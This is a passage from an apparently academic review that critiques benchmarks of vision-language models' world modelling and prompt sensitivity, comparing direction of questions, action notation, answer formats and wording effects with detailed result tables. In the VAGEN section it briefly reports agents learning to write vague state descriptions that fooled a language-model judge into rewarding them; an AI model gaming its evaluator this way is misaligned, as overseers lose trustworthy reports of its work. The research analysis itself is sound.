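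This procedure may give away the answer. In one of the benchmark's sample questions, the three wrong options are copies of the correct row, one with a rotation set to zero, one with the last number moved to the front, and one with three signs reversed. Someone who had never seen the pictures could compare the four rows and choose the one that the others seem to be based on.

The scores fit this suspicion. Averaged over the 34 models, accuracy on inverse questions rises from about 28% at the mid level to 43% at the low level. Accuracy on forward questions, where the options are pictures and the row of numbers is part of the question, rises only from about 29% to 32%. Most of the apparent recovery with numbers therefore comes from inverse questions, where the options are edited rows. Claude Opus 4 is an extreme case, scoring about 33% on forward questions and 73% on inverse ones with low-level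 actions. Running the inverse questions without their pictures would show how much the options alone reveal.

ActionEQA's forward questions come closest to a fair test of words against numbers. Both levels have 947 of them, with the same split between the two datasets, and the verbal descriptions can include amounts, as in "Tilt clockwise around X-axis by 23.6 degrees". On these questions, the dip nearly disappears on average. Notation could still have an effect, because many models were close to guessing at both levels, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, scored about 43% with words and 50% with numbers, so numbers may be easier for a capable model even though they look less readable.

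ActionEQA tested many models, so it can also show how a ranking depends on the level. On the inverse questions from BridgeData V2, GPT-4.1 led Claude Opus 4 by 19 points with high-level actions (71.6% to 52.2%) but trailed it by 40 points with low-level actions (34.0% to 74.2%). An overall average would hide this reversal. The reversal cannot be attributed to notation, however, because of the possible clue in the low-level options.

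All the models tested in ENACT and ActionEQA date from 2025 or earlier. A stronger model that rarely fails in any notation would score about the same in all of them.

### A question or a command

Action text can also change from a question about a scene into an instruction to act in it. Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, tested this while studying how much general knowledge vision-language-action models (VLAs) keep. VLAs are VLMs trained further to control robots. In the simulated test, two pictures lie on a table and the robot answers by putting a cube on one of them. For a question about animals, the instruction might be to put the cube on the picture of the sheep.

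Ordinary VLMs can't move a cube, so they answered in text. The question version asked whether the model saw the object and, if so, whether it was on the left or right. The command version was "Put cube on" followed by the object. Both versions asked for the letter of the correct option, left or right, so the correct answer, the answer format and the 50% chance level stayed the same.

The table gives accuracy in percent, first with the question and then with the command, for pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. The last row is the plain average of the 12 categories.

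| Category | InternVL3.5-8B | Ovis2.5-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 95 → 88 | 89 → 73 | 89 → 78 | 86 → 55 |
| Attribute | 68 → 69 | 69 → 65 | 64 → 57 | 68 → 62 |
| State | 64 → 61 | 69 → 67 | 68 → 56 | 67 → 58 |
| Color | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 94 | 100 → 100 |
| Shape | 89 → 79 | 98 → 97 | 90 → 79 | 97 → 88 |
| Symmetry | 69 → 73 | 83 → 70 | 78 → 63 | 81 → 50 |
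| Counting | 52 → 57 | 59 → 57 | 62 → 55 | 65 → 60 |
| Time | 99 → 100 | 99 → 100 | 99 → 85 | 98 → 98 |
| Public information | 85 → 80 | 88 → 87 | 80 → 74 | 83 → 80 |
| Traffic | 75 → 70 | 85 → 83 | 86 → 67 | 93 → 80 |
| Celebrity | 99 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 73 | 100 → 100 |
| Living world | 91 → 90 | 97 → 96 | 94 → 88 | 95 → 95 |
| Average | 82.2 → 80.6 | 86.3 → 82.9 | 84.2 → 72.4 | 86.1 → 77.2 |

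Kachaev and colleagues say the command slightly reduced accuracy for some models and categories. That summary is fair for their purpose of comparing VLMs with robot models. Most of the robot models scored near 50% on everything except colors and shapes, so the VLMs stayed well ahead with either prompt.

The change has a large effect on how the VLMs compare with one another. InternVL3.5-8B came last of the four with the question and second with the command, overtaking both Qwen models. It averaged 3.9 points below Qwen3-8B with the question and 3.4 points above it with the command. Most categories have 150 different items, which gives each average a standard error of about one point, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the reversal.

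Qwen2.5-7B identified the right celebrity every time when it got a question, but only 73% of the time when it got a command. Missing knowledge of what the celebrities looked like was presumably not the cause. With a command, Qwen3-8B dropped from 81% to exactly the chance level on symmetry, but it still scored 100% on colors with the same command. It must have been able to interpret the command, so the effect of the wording seems to depend on the difficulty of the item.

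The command also omits the question of where the object is, so the model has to infer that "left" means putting the cube on the left-hand picture. The drop could come from the imperative style, the missing question or both. A third version could test this by following the command with a question about which side the cube should go on. If accuracy recovered, the missing question would be the more likely cause.

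In the study's main comparison, Kachaev and colleagues report that VLMs outscored the robot models derived from them by roughly 20 to 40 points in most areas, but the VLMs received questions while the robot models received commands. In the four VLMs above, the change of wording alone lowered average scores by 1.6 to 11.8 points. Part of the gap may therefore come from the prompt rather than from lost knowledge.

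Rewording can also affect robot models, which differ from VLMs in that their scores depend on physical control as well as understanding. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these models on simulated robots with reworded instructions. One version of π0, a widely used robot model, completed 68.1% of the original tasks, 61.5% when the instruction described an object by its appearance instead of naming it, 58.0% when it used less common verbs, and 39.2% when it added a negation about an irrelevant object. With the less common verbs, the robot still reached for the correct object 99.3% of the time, compared with 100% originally, so most of the extra failures came later, in grasping the object or putting it in the right place. A fall in a robot's success rate after rewording is therefore weak evidence about how well a VLM would understand the same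 words.

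## Changing how the world-model question is posed

After choosing a notation for actions, an evaluator still has to choose the direction of the question, the form of the answer, and whether to instruct the model to describe the current state and predict the next one before answering. Most studies change several of these together, which makes a higher score in one version hard to interpret.

### From a robot recording to a question

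ENACT varies the direction of the question, but the answer is always a list of numbers in the right order. Its scenes come from BEHAVIOR, a simulator in which robots do household chores. The simulator provides the scene graph at every moment, so a program can find each point where a state or relation changes. Wang and colleagues track 11 kinds of change, including Open, Inside, Cooked and LeftGrasping, and call the frames where these changes occur key frames.

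Some changes are too brief or too small to make a fair question. The simulator may register a bowl as on the table before a viewer would see it there, so a new state must last at least 40 frames (about 1.3 seconds). A second filter removes flicker, such as when a plate shakes in the robot's gripper. The program also drops a frame if its change is nearly identical to the last accepted one (a cosine similarity of 0.97 or more between the two lists of changes).

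A recording typically yields 30 or more key frames, and an item uses three to ten of them. The sampling may skip frames, but each picture must differ visibly from the one before it. Let E(j, i) be 1 if the change from frame j to frame i is visible, and 0 otherwise. The number of valid sequences of ℓ frames that end in frame i is then

N(ℓ, i) = Σ N(ℓ − 1, j) · E(j, i), summed over all j < i, with N(1, i) = 1.

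To draw a sequence of L frames, the program picks frame i as the last one with probability proportional to N(L, i), then works backward, choosing each earlier frame in the same way. This makes every valid sequence equally likely. Thirty key frames allow up to 30 million ten-frame sequences.

Skipping also affects difficulty. If every pair of frames were usable, neighboring pictures would be about eight key frames apart on average in a three-picture item and about three apart in a ten-picture item. Longer items therefore tend to have smaller changes between pictures as well as more steps. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy with length to trouble with memory and tracking, but these smaller visual changes probably contribute.

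The actions are the visible scene-graph changes between neighboring pictures, and the program shuffles either the later pictures or the actions. ENACT has 8,972 items, about 560 for each combination of direction and length. Seven proprietary models, 23 open models and three trained annotators answered them. All three annotators answered a shared sample of 240 items and agreed completely on 184.

### The inverse advantage and its exceptions

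The table gives task accuracy in percent for GPT-5 and for people. The gap is inverse minus forward, in percentage points.

| Pictures | GPT-5, forward | GPT-5, inverse | Gap | People, forward | People, inverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80.59 | 86.19 | 5.6 | 90.38 | 91.78 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 62.72 | 72.65 | 9.9 | 92.16 | 90.24 | −1.9 |
| 5 | 47.13 | 59.65 | 12.5 | 89.74 | 88.70 | −1.0 |
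| 6 | 33.62 | 43.73 | 10.1 | 85.71 | 88.15 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 20.24 | 33.68 | 13.4 | 88.31 | 89.53 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 11.58 | 24.04 | 12.5 | 87.02 | 92.28 | 5.3 |
| 9 | 7.30 | 17.15 | 9.9 | 85.58 | 87.73 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 13.00 | 8.0 | 84.00 | 85.00 | 1.0 |

At six pictures, GPT-5's ten-point gap is about 3.5 standard errors, although that figure is somewhat too high because the items overlap. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a larger gap at the same length, scoring 29.79% on forward items and 43.38% on inverse items. GPT-5's gap narrows again on the longest items only because its accuracy is already low. The ratio of inverse to forward items it solved rises from 1.3 at six pictures to 2.6 at ten.

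Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that all models consistently do better on the inverse task. This is nearly true of task accuracy. Inverse scores were higher for 27 of the 30 models at three pictures, for 29 at four, and for all 30 at five and six. For two of the exceptions at three pictures, Gemma-3-4B and Idefics3-8B, the forward and inverse scores differed by less than two points. The third, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, solved 51.40% of the forward items but only 39.34% of the inverse ones. Its inverse score is below chance and may have more to do with how the model replied than with how well it understood the scenes.

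Pairwise accuracy has more exceptions to the inverse advantage. Idefics3-8B did better in the forward direction at every length, and Gemma-3-4B did so from three pictures to eight. GPT-5 mini, one of the strongest models in the study, also scored higher forward at three pictures (87.50% to 85.05%). The inverse advantage is a strong tendency, but it is weakest when the items are short or the model is small.

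The inverse advantage also appears outside the simulator. Wang and colleagues filmed three real scenes, annotated them by hand and built 960 items from the videos. On the four-picture items, InternVL3.5-241B scored 50% forward and 85% inverse, a wider gap than its 43.38% and 59.76% in the simulator. The pattern was less consistent in a smaller check, where changes in physical contact between objects could also create key frames. The inverse score was higher at most lengths, but at five pictures the forward score led by 36.67% to 30.00%. Wang and colleagues say the advantage held at all lengths in that check, which isn't quite right, though with about 30 items per length, the reversal amounts to two items.

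### Why inverse items might be easier

Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage to models being better at looking back over events in language than at simulating in pictures what an action will do. This explanation is plausible for systems trained on vast amounts of text, but looking forward or back is not the only difference between the two directions.

One difference is that the model sorts pictures in a forward item and sentences in an inverse one. Sentences can give away part of their own order. In one of ENACT's six-picture inverse items, one action has the robot grasp a frying pan with its left gripper, and another has it put the pan on a burner and let go. The first must come before the second, which cuts the 120 possible orders to 60 without any need for the pictures. Forward items don't offer this help because their actions are already in order. Running the inverse items without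 pictures would show how far a model can get by this kind of deduction. Another test would keep the forward direction but replace the shuffled pictures with written descriptions of the states. If scores then rose to the inverse level, the medium would explain the gap better than the direction of reasoning does.

Inverse items also require less searching, since the model compares nine neighboring pairs rather than up to 45 candidate pictures, as noted earlier. An early mistake may also do more harm in a forward item. A model that puts the wrong picture second has to judge the next action from a state that never occurred at that point, whereas in an inverse item the pictures stay in their correct order whatever the model has answered.

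ENACT's verifier adds a further difference. It accepts any reply that matches the reference order exactly. Otherwise it compares sets of changes at each step k. Let V_k be the changes visible in the true step, F_k all the changes in the true step, and P_k the changes implied by the model's answer. The rules are:

- Forward: V_k ⊆ P_k at every step, so the answer may add changes.
- Inverse: P_k ⊆ F_k at every step, so the answer may omit changes.

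Suppose that in the true step the fridge opens and the robot lets go of the fridge handle, and both changes are visible. An action that includes only the fridge opening would pass in an inverse item, but a pair of pictures in which the fridge opens and the robot keeps hold of the handle would fail in a forward item.

The verifier's leniency toward partial answers hardly affects task accuracy. Only 1.65% of GPT-5's accepted answers left out part of a change. Even if all of them were inverse answers and the verifier had rejected them, the six-picture gap would shrink only from 10.1 points to about 8.8. The leniency could affect pairwise accuracy much more. Of the individual steps the verifier accepted, 15.31% of GPT-5's were partial matches, compared with 3.62% of people's. Wang and colleagues don't split these figures by direction. If the partial matches all fell on inverse items, they would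 account for about 20 points at six pictures, far more than GPT-5's pairwise lead of 4.6. Task accuracy is therefore the safer evidence for the inverse advantage, although ENACT reports pairwise accuracy in its main results table.

The answer format can also produce an error pattern that seems to come from the model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues sorted GPT-5's errors on inverse items into types and found that omissions and hallucinations (changes that didn't happen at that step) each made up 41.8%. They call this balance remarkable, but it follows from the task and so isn't evidence about how the model reasons. The model can only rearrange the actions it receives, so every misplaced action is missing from one step and surplus in another. As long as a reply uses each action once, the two counts have to match. In forward items, the program works out the implied changes from the rearranged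 pictures, so their number can vary, and the shares differ (43.9% hallucinations and 37.1% omissions).

### One transition at a time

ENACT's models date from August 2024 to August 2025. A later benchmark that shares two authors with ENACT, *WOVEN* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), can show whether the inverse advantage remains when the search is equal in both directions. *WOVEN* tests 38 models on short clips from a video generator. The generator produces several clips from one starting picture, each showing different actions. Each question shows part of a transition and asks for the rest, with four options. The wrong options usually come from other clips with the same starting picture, and each question uses one of 30 wordings drawn at random.

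The table shows accuracy in percent for the four strongest models and for people. Ordering means putting several frames in the right sequence, and adjacency means identifying the frames immediately before and after a given one.

| | Forward | Inverse | Ordering | Adjacency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8 | 81.7 | 57.1 | 27.0 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 77.6 | 77.5 | 63.4 | 26.5 |
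| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 74.7 | 74.7 | 49.4 | 28.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 76.3 | 76.6 | 30.8 | 25.3 |

The inverse advantage disappears on WOVEN. Newer models can't be the whole reason, because Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 40.42% forward and 53.48% inverse on ENACT's four-picture items, but 74.7% in both directions on WOVEN. If models were generally worse at predicting outcomes than at inferring actions, some of the gap should remain with a single transition. Some should also remain if pictures were harder to choose among than sentences, since WOVEN's outcomes are pictures and its actions presumably appear as text. WOVEN removes the sequence, so questions in both directions involve judging one step and rejecting three wrong options.

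Much of ENACT's gap therefore most likely comes from the heavier search in forward ordering. The comparison isn't conclusive, however, because the scenes differ. The wrong options in WOVEN's forward questions may also be easier to reject than those in its inverse questions, which would hide a real difference in ability.

Changing the question to one about time has a much larger effect than reversing its direction. All four columns have a chance level of 25%, and people score almost the same on each, yet GPT-5.4 falls from 83.8% on forward questions to 27.0% on adjacency. Which model ranks higher can also depend on the kind of question. Gemma-4-31B is slightly ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-72B in both directions but almost 19 points behind it on ordering.

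Fan and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on one group of questions at a time, which gives another kind of evidence about whether the framings draw on the same ability. Training on forward questions alone raised accuracy by 48 points on questions about what a different action would have produced, and by 25 points on questions about what the scene looked like beforehand. But only the four temporal training sets greatly improved accuracy on adjacency questions, raising it from 25.7% to between 55.6% and 58.7%, while the other seven changed it by less than five points. Even between ordering and adjacency, training on one did not improve the other. A high score on predicting outcomes is therefore weak evidence that a model can put events in order, so the two need separate tests.

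### Reordering, choosing, comparing and drawing

So far, the model has answered by either writing out an order or picking an option. The table compares these two answer formats with two others, using the example of the robot that opens a fridge.

| Form of answer | What the model does | Guessing | What else could cause a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder | Puts the later pictures in order | 1 in 2 with three pictures, 1 in 120 with six | Losing track partway, or writing the list incorrectly |
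| Choose | Picks the picture that follows from opening the fridge | 25% with four options | Favoring one position among the options |
| Compare likelihoods | Gives the real next picture a higher probability than a false one | 50% | Preferring short sentences or common pictures |
| Generate | Draws the kitchen with the fridge open | No fixed level | Poor drawing, or a poor judge of drawings |

Asking a model to choose among options allows the most precise diagnosis, because the evaluator decides what is wrong with each wrong option. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) introduces WM-ABench, a multiple-choice benchmark with over 100,000 questions from six simulated environments. The questions test 23 narrow abilities in two stages, starting with perception of the present scene, such as which object is larger or which way an object is moving,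 and then prediction of what will happen next.

Gao and colleagues make each wrong option for a prediction question from a true transition (S, a, S′), where action a turns state S into S′. They either keep the starting state and simulate a different action, or keep the action and simulate it from a different starting state. Each resulting picture looks much like the right one but is the true outcome of a different action or starting state. A model that only recognizes a typical "object pushed" picture should fail on these options.

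The study included 660 experiments on 15 models. Among the models that took the full test, Qwen2-VL-72B did best, averaging 67.7% on perception and 47.5% on prediction. Its accuracy varied widely by action and simulator. In ManiSkill, a simulator of robot arms, it correctly predicted the result of dropping an object 95.3% of the time and of lifting one 91.4% of the time, but its accuracy was close to chance when the robot pushed the object. In another simulator, its accuracy on dropping was only 59.2%. On predictions over several navigation steps, the best model scored 43.8%, compared with 90.0% for people.

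Gao and colleagues then tested newer models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 questions per task. In a driving simulator, navigation accuracy rose from 60% for GPT-4o to between 81% and 85%, while people scored 98%. Static perception was roughly at human level. All these models are now more than a year old, so the pattern of strengths is more useful than the exact scores. The scoring also skipped replies the program couldn't read, which may inflate the score of a model that garbles its answers mainly on hard questions.

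The multiple-choice format also let Gao and colleagues test whether models fail to predict outcomes because they misread the starting picture. Counting only items where the model had perceived the state correctly changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +4.0 points across four models and three physical events. Misperception of the properties they checked therefore explains very little of the failure on those events.

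Evaluators can compare likelihoods instead of using the model's reply. A language model assigns a probability to any continuation, so an evaluator can check whether it assigns a higher probability to a real sequence than to a false one. Qiu, Ziser and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Predict Future States?*, did this with nine VLMs and 250 real sequences, each made up of a picture, an action and a second picture. They created false versions by replacing the action with a random one, replacing the second picture with a random one or a copy of the first, or swapping the two pictures.

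If the models understood the actions, they should nearly always have preferred the real version, but they mostly did so about half the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the best result against random actions, 60.08% when scoring the action, and reached 67.34% against copied pictures. With about 250 sequences, the standard error near 50% is 3.2 points, so these two results are probably better than guessing, even allowing for the number of comparisons. Most of the others are hard to distinguish from guessing. In the forward direction, where they score the second picture, the models showed little sign of understanding the actions.

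An accuracy near 50% is weaker evidence of ignorance here than in multiple choice. The comparison asks whether

log p(a | o₁, o₂) > log p(a′ | o₁, o₂),

where a is the real action, a′ the false one, and o₁ and o₂ the pictures. A short, common phrase such as "open the fridge" is more probable than a long description of a pineapple, almost regardless of the pictures. Since the false actions are random, this habit favors the real action as often as the false one. It adds noise and pulls the result toward 50%, and a small amount of real knowledge could disappear in it. Subtracting log p(a), the action's probability without pictures, from each side's score would remove much of the effect.

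WM-ABench and the likelihood study both find that VLMs fall far short of reliable world models, but they differ on how much the models have learned. A model that predicts dropped objects correctly 95.3% of the time has learned something about falling, at least in that simulator, whereas a flat 50% would suggest that it had learned nothing. Part of the difference comes from the models, since Gao and colleagues mostly tested much larger ones. The two test formats also measure different things. Multiple choice presents the alternatives side by side and tells the model what to compare, while the likelihood test measures which outcomes the model assigns high probability without being asked a question. A model could do well on the first and badly on the second, much as a person can recognize the right answer without being able to produce it.

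In the last form in the table, the model produces the answer itself. Qiu and colleagues also had Chameleon-7B and Liquid-8B, which can output both images and text, draw the next picture. GPT-4o scored each drawing on whether it carried out the action and whether it left everything else unchanged, and the lower score counted. Without further training, Chameleon-7B averaged 0.17 and Liquid-8B averaged 0.84. Training on real sequences raised the averages to 3.26 and 4.04, and adding automatically labeled video raised them to 3.67 and 4.32. SmartEdit, a specialized image editor, averaged 3.41.

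The separate scores show that the drawings fail mainly at carrying out the action. The best version of Chameleon averaged 7.80 for leaving the rest of the picture unchanged and 3.71 for carrying out the action. On WhatsUp, a set of questions about spatial relations, the scores were 7.25 and 0.54. The model mostly returned the first picture without the requested change. Qiu and colleagues relied on GPT-4o for scoring because four other automatic measures gave high scores to an exact copy of the first picture. But WM-ABench shows that GPT-4o also has trouble following actions, so the human ratings they also collected are valuable.

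Qiu and colleagues conclude that inferring actions is much easier to learn than predicting outcomes. In their inverse task the model produces a sentence, while in their forward task it produces an entire picture, and they score the two on different scales. The difference in difficulty is surely real for anyone who wants to train such a system. But as evidence about direction, it has the same weakness as ENACT, to a greater degree, because the output medium changes along with the question.

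### Telling the model to simulate first

A prompt can also ask the model to write down what it sees and what it expects to happen before it answers. The most detailed study of this kind comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, a group led by a different Wang from ENACT's. They used five templates for what a model writes before it acts:

- No thinking: the action alone.
- Free thinking: any reasoning the model likes.
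- State estimation: a description of the current state, then reasoning.
- Next-state prediction: reasoning, then a prediction of the next state.
- World modeling: a description, reasoning and a prediction.

Each task takes several turns, and the model gets a new picture after each turn. In Sokoban it pushes a box onto a target, and in FrozenLake it crosses a grid without falling into a hole. In the navigation task it looks for an object in a simulated home, and in the robot-arm task it places, stacks or aligns objects or operates a drawer. In the last task it writes code that reproduces a drawing.

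The table gives success rates from 0 to 1, except for drawing, where the score measures similarity to the target. All rows use Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. In every row but the first, Wang and colleagues trained the model on the tasks by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for succeeding and for following its template.

| Model and template | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Navigation | Robot arm | Drawing | Mean |
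|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, free thinking | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Trained, no thinking | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Trained, free thinking | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Trained, state estimation | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Trained, next-state prediction | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Trained, world modeling | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

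Most of the rise from 0.21 to 0.76 comes from training rather than from asking for a simulation. Training with the free-thinking template takes the model from 0.21 to 0.67, and using the world-modeling template instead adds 0.09. That 0.09 is the effect of training a model with a different template, not of giving an existing model a new prompt. The appendix specifies the free-thinking format for the untrained models, so the results don't establish how the other templates would affect them.

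The 0.09 difference is also concentrated in a few tasks. World modeling adds 0.04 or less in Sokoban, FrozenLake and drawing. Its largest gain is with the robot arm, mainly from the drawer task, where success rises from 0.00 to 0.88. That task accounts for about half of the overall difference between the two templates. The robot-arm scores are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests only eight attempts per task, and the table doesn't show how much scores vary across repeated training runs. A zero also doesn't always indicate poor reasoning. The model trained without thinking scored 0.00 in navigation, while the untrained model scored 0.24, so the training itself probably went wrong.

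Wang and colleagues also varied the notation the trained model had to use for its states. Natural language used sentences such as "the box is to the right of the player". The symbolic notation represented the grid as characters, with P for the player and X for the box. The structured notation listed coordinates.

| Notation for states | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
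| Structured | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Symbolic | 0.49 | 0.49 | not tested |

In the two grid games, sentences worked best. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had too little exposure to symbolic grids and couldn't read exact coordinates from a picture. For the robot arm, the prompt already listed object positions, so the structured notation mostly required copying. The abstract calls structured formats essential for precise manipulation, but the scores of 0.94 and 0.91 are too close to support that claim; if there were eight attempts per task, they differ by one attempt.

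The FrozenLake prompt describes the tiles as slippery and says the player may slide sideways, although Wang and colleagues had switched slipping off. A model that relied on this description would predict the wrong next states. A trained model can learn from thousands of games that the description is wrong, while an untrained one has only three turns to find out. This error in the prompt may explain some of the gap between them.

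Written simulations also need checking. In a fuller version of the method, a language model checked the descriptions and predictions and rewarded the accurate ones. This raised the mean to 0.82, but some agents learned to write vague, all-purpose descriptions that the judge marked as correct. A model can fill in the "current state" part of a template without using it to decide anything.

Testing the prompt alone would require one untrained model, a fixed set of items and all five templates, with a limit on length so that the longer templates don't score higher merely because they allow more text. ENACT would suit this test because its forward template already tells the model to apply each action to the current state and find the matching picture. However, the template also forbids any reasoning in the reply. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason before their visible reply begins,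 but models that can't do this have to produce the list immediately. Some of the gap between their ENACT scores may therefore reflect whether they could simulate the actions before answering.

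## Changing the wording, the options and their order

Nearly every multiple-choice benchmark has an instruction, labeled options and an order in which the parts appear. Three large studies varied these features and reported effects ranging from a point or two to a model moving from second-last place to first. The effects vary this much largely because the studies changed different things and measured the results differently.

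### Sixty-one prompts for the same questions

*Promptception* tested ten models from 2024 with 61 prompts in 15 categories. Eight are open models with 1 to 38 billion parameters, and the other two, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are proprietary. The researchers kept the questions, options and images fixed and changed the text around them. Their baseline prompt simply asks for the letter of the right option.

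The models were tested on three benchmarks. MMStar has 1,500 questions about single images, MMMU-Pro has 1,730 exam questions, and MVBench has 4,000 questions about videos. The proprietary models answered questions on only 100 of the videos, which gives a standard error of about 5 points, so the swings in their MVBench scores are weak evidence.

The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in percent for each category on MMStar. With the baseline prompt, GPT-4o scored 53.5% and InternVL2.5-38B, the largest open model, scored 68.5%.

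| Category | Example | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5-38B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option labels | "(A)" or "Option A:" | 51.4–53.5 | 68.0–68.5 |
| Structured formatting | The question inside headings or JSON code | 51.1–58.7 | 64.2–68.9 |
| Position of the instruction | Before the question | 52.6–53.0 | 69.3–69.6 |
| Poor language | Misspellings, all capitals | 51.8–53.9 | 67.3–68.7 |
| Length | A long paragraph of general advice | 57.5–58.4 | 67.7–68.7 |
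| Reasoning | Think step by step | 62.5–64.8 | 59.5–68.0 |
| Ambiguity and probability | A 25% chance that A is right | 53.1–57.7 | 64.9–68.3 |
| Audience | Explain it to a ten-year-old | 55.3–57.6 | 66.5–67.5 |
| Role play | Act as a careless student | 28.3–56.9 | 64.9–67.9 |
| Bias | Avoid stereotypes | 54.3–57.3 | 66.7–68.7 |
| Focus | Look only at the image | 47.5–58.5 | 67.0–68.1 |
| Answer form | Reply "Answer: B", or only "B" | 51.0–62.3 | 63.3–68.4 |
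| Penalties | A wrong answer costs points | 57.3–59.7 | 64.3–65.3 |
| Rewards | A $100 tip for the right answer | 56.4–58.0 | 67.5–68.1 |
| Competition | The final question of a quiz show | 47.1–55.5 | 64.9–66.0 |

In these two models, the option labels and the position of the instruction had the least effect. To compare categories across all the models, the researchers used the standard deviation of the scores within each category. Six categories exceeded their threshold of 0.78 points in most open models: structured formatting, reasoning, ambiguity, audience, role play and answer form. In the proprietary models, all 15 categories did. This measure can miss a large effect if every prompt in a category changes the score by a similar amount. For example, GPT-4o's scores with the four reasoning prompts are within 2.3 points of one another, but all are at least nine points above the baseline.

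The study's headline figure is a shift in accuracy of up to 15%. GPT-4o gained about 15 points on MMMU-Pro, rising from 53.5% to 68.0%, when prompted to work through the question in parts. Some drops were larger. For example, InternVL2.5-1B, the smallest model, fell from 60.6% to 37.0% on MVBench when warned that wrong answers would be penalized.

Much of the variation in GPT-4o's scores follows the required answer form. On MMStar, it scored 51.0% with a bare instruction to reply with only the letter and 57.8% with a bare instruction to reply in the form "Answer: B". The researchers conclude that penalties can improve proprietary models, but most of the apparent benefit in GPT-4o probably came from the answer form. All four penalty prompts also required "Answer: B", and the model's best score with them was only 1.9 points higher than with the bare instruction to use that form. It is unclear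 why the form helped GPT-4o, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with it (52.4% against 53.1%).

The two groups of models also received different versions of many prompts. The reasoning prompts let the proprietary models write out their reasoning, as long as the last line gave the answer, but told the open models to respond only with the letter. The conclusion that step-by-step reasoning doesn't help open models is therefore hard to assess. It may still be right, because a separate prompt that specified only the last line of the reply didn't help InternVL2.5-38B either (67.1%).

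### What remains when the task stays the same

Some of the 61 prompts change the task. For example, the careless-student prompt tells the model to overlook details and make frequent mistakes. With this prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on MMStar fell to 28.3%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 51.5% to 20.1%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. The study's measure therefore counts InternVL as more robust than the other two, although it largely did not follow the instruction.

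Another prompt gives option A a 25% chance of being correct. With four options, this is no better than chance, but it draws attention to A. A third prompt includes the false claim that C was the answer to 70% of similar questions, which lowered InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy on MMMU-Pro from 49.5% to 40.9%.

The table uses the published scores to show how the gap in points between each model's lowest and highest MMStar score changes when these prompts are removed. The third column leaves out the careless student prompt and both statements about probability. The fourth also leaves out the four reasoning prompts and the one that specifies only the last line of the reply. The last column keeps only 11 surface changes: the option labels, simple "Question" and "Options" headings, the position of the instruction, and poor spelling, grammar, capitals or punctuation.

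| Model | All 59 image prompts | Without the three prompts | Also without reasoning | Surface changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.5 | 17.7 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.0 | 12.6 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 10.1 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 12.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 22.6 | 22.6 | 22.6 | 5.2 |

The careless-student prompt accounts for the whole change between the second and third columns, because neither statement about probability produced a highest or lowest score. The fourth column still includes some doubtful prompts. One tells the model to base its answer only on the question and options, which amounts to telling it to ignore the picture. Another adds three options, including "Not sure".

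Surface changes shifted the ten models' MMStar scores by 1.2 to 5.2 points, with GPT-4o in the middle of that range. Since a single MMStar score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, many of these differences would be hard to distinguish from noise on a new set of questions.

This affects one of the study's main conclusions, that proprietary models are more sensitive to phrasing. The researchers suggest this is because developers train these models more thoroughly to follow instructions, so even a subtle change in the instruction has an effect. They think open models of 7 to 38 billion parameters vary less because they follow instructions less closely, while the 1-billion-parameter model varies because of its limited capacity. The careless-student results fit this explanation well.

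The researchers also compared models within groups of encouraging, neutral and misleading prompts and found the same pattern each time, but the neutral group includes different answer forms and a prompt that leaves room for reasoning. When only surface features changed, the proprietary models still had the widest ranges on MMMU-Pro (4.8 and 4.2 points), but not on MMStar. The evidence that proprietary models respond more strongly to what an instruction asks for is therefore much better than the evidence that they are more sensitive to its wording.

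### Labels, brackets and commas

Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored Flaws in Multiple-Choice VQA Evaluations*, found much larger effects from changes that look even smaller. They varied three features of the option list:

- the labels: A/B/C/D, a/b/c/d, 1/2/3/4 or I/II/III/IV
- the delimiter between a label and its option: a colon, a dot, one bracket or two
- the separator between options: a line break, a comma or a semicolon

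This gives 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 formats. The researchers tested seven open models of about 4 to 7 billion parameters on five datasets. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, to cancel out any preference for a position. The paper reports a total of 6,807,192 evaluations, but its counts for the five datasets sum to 6,870,192, so two digits seem to have been swapped.

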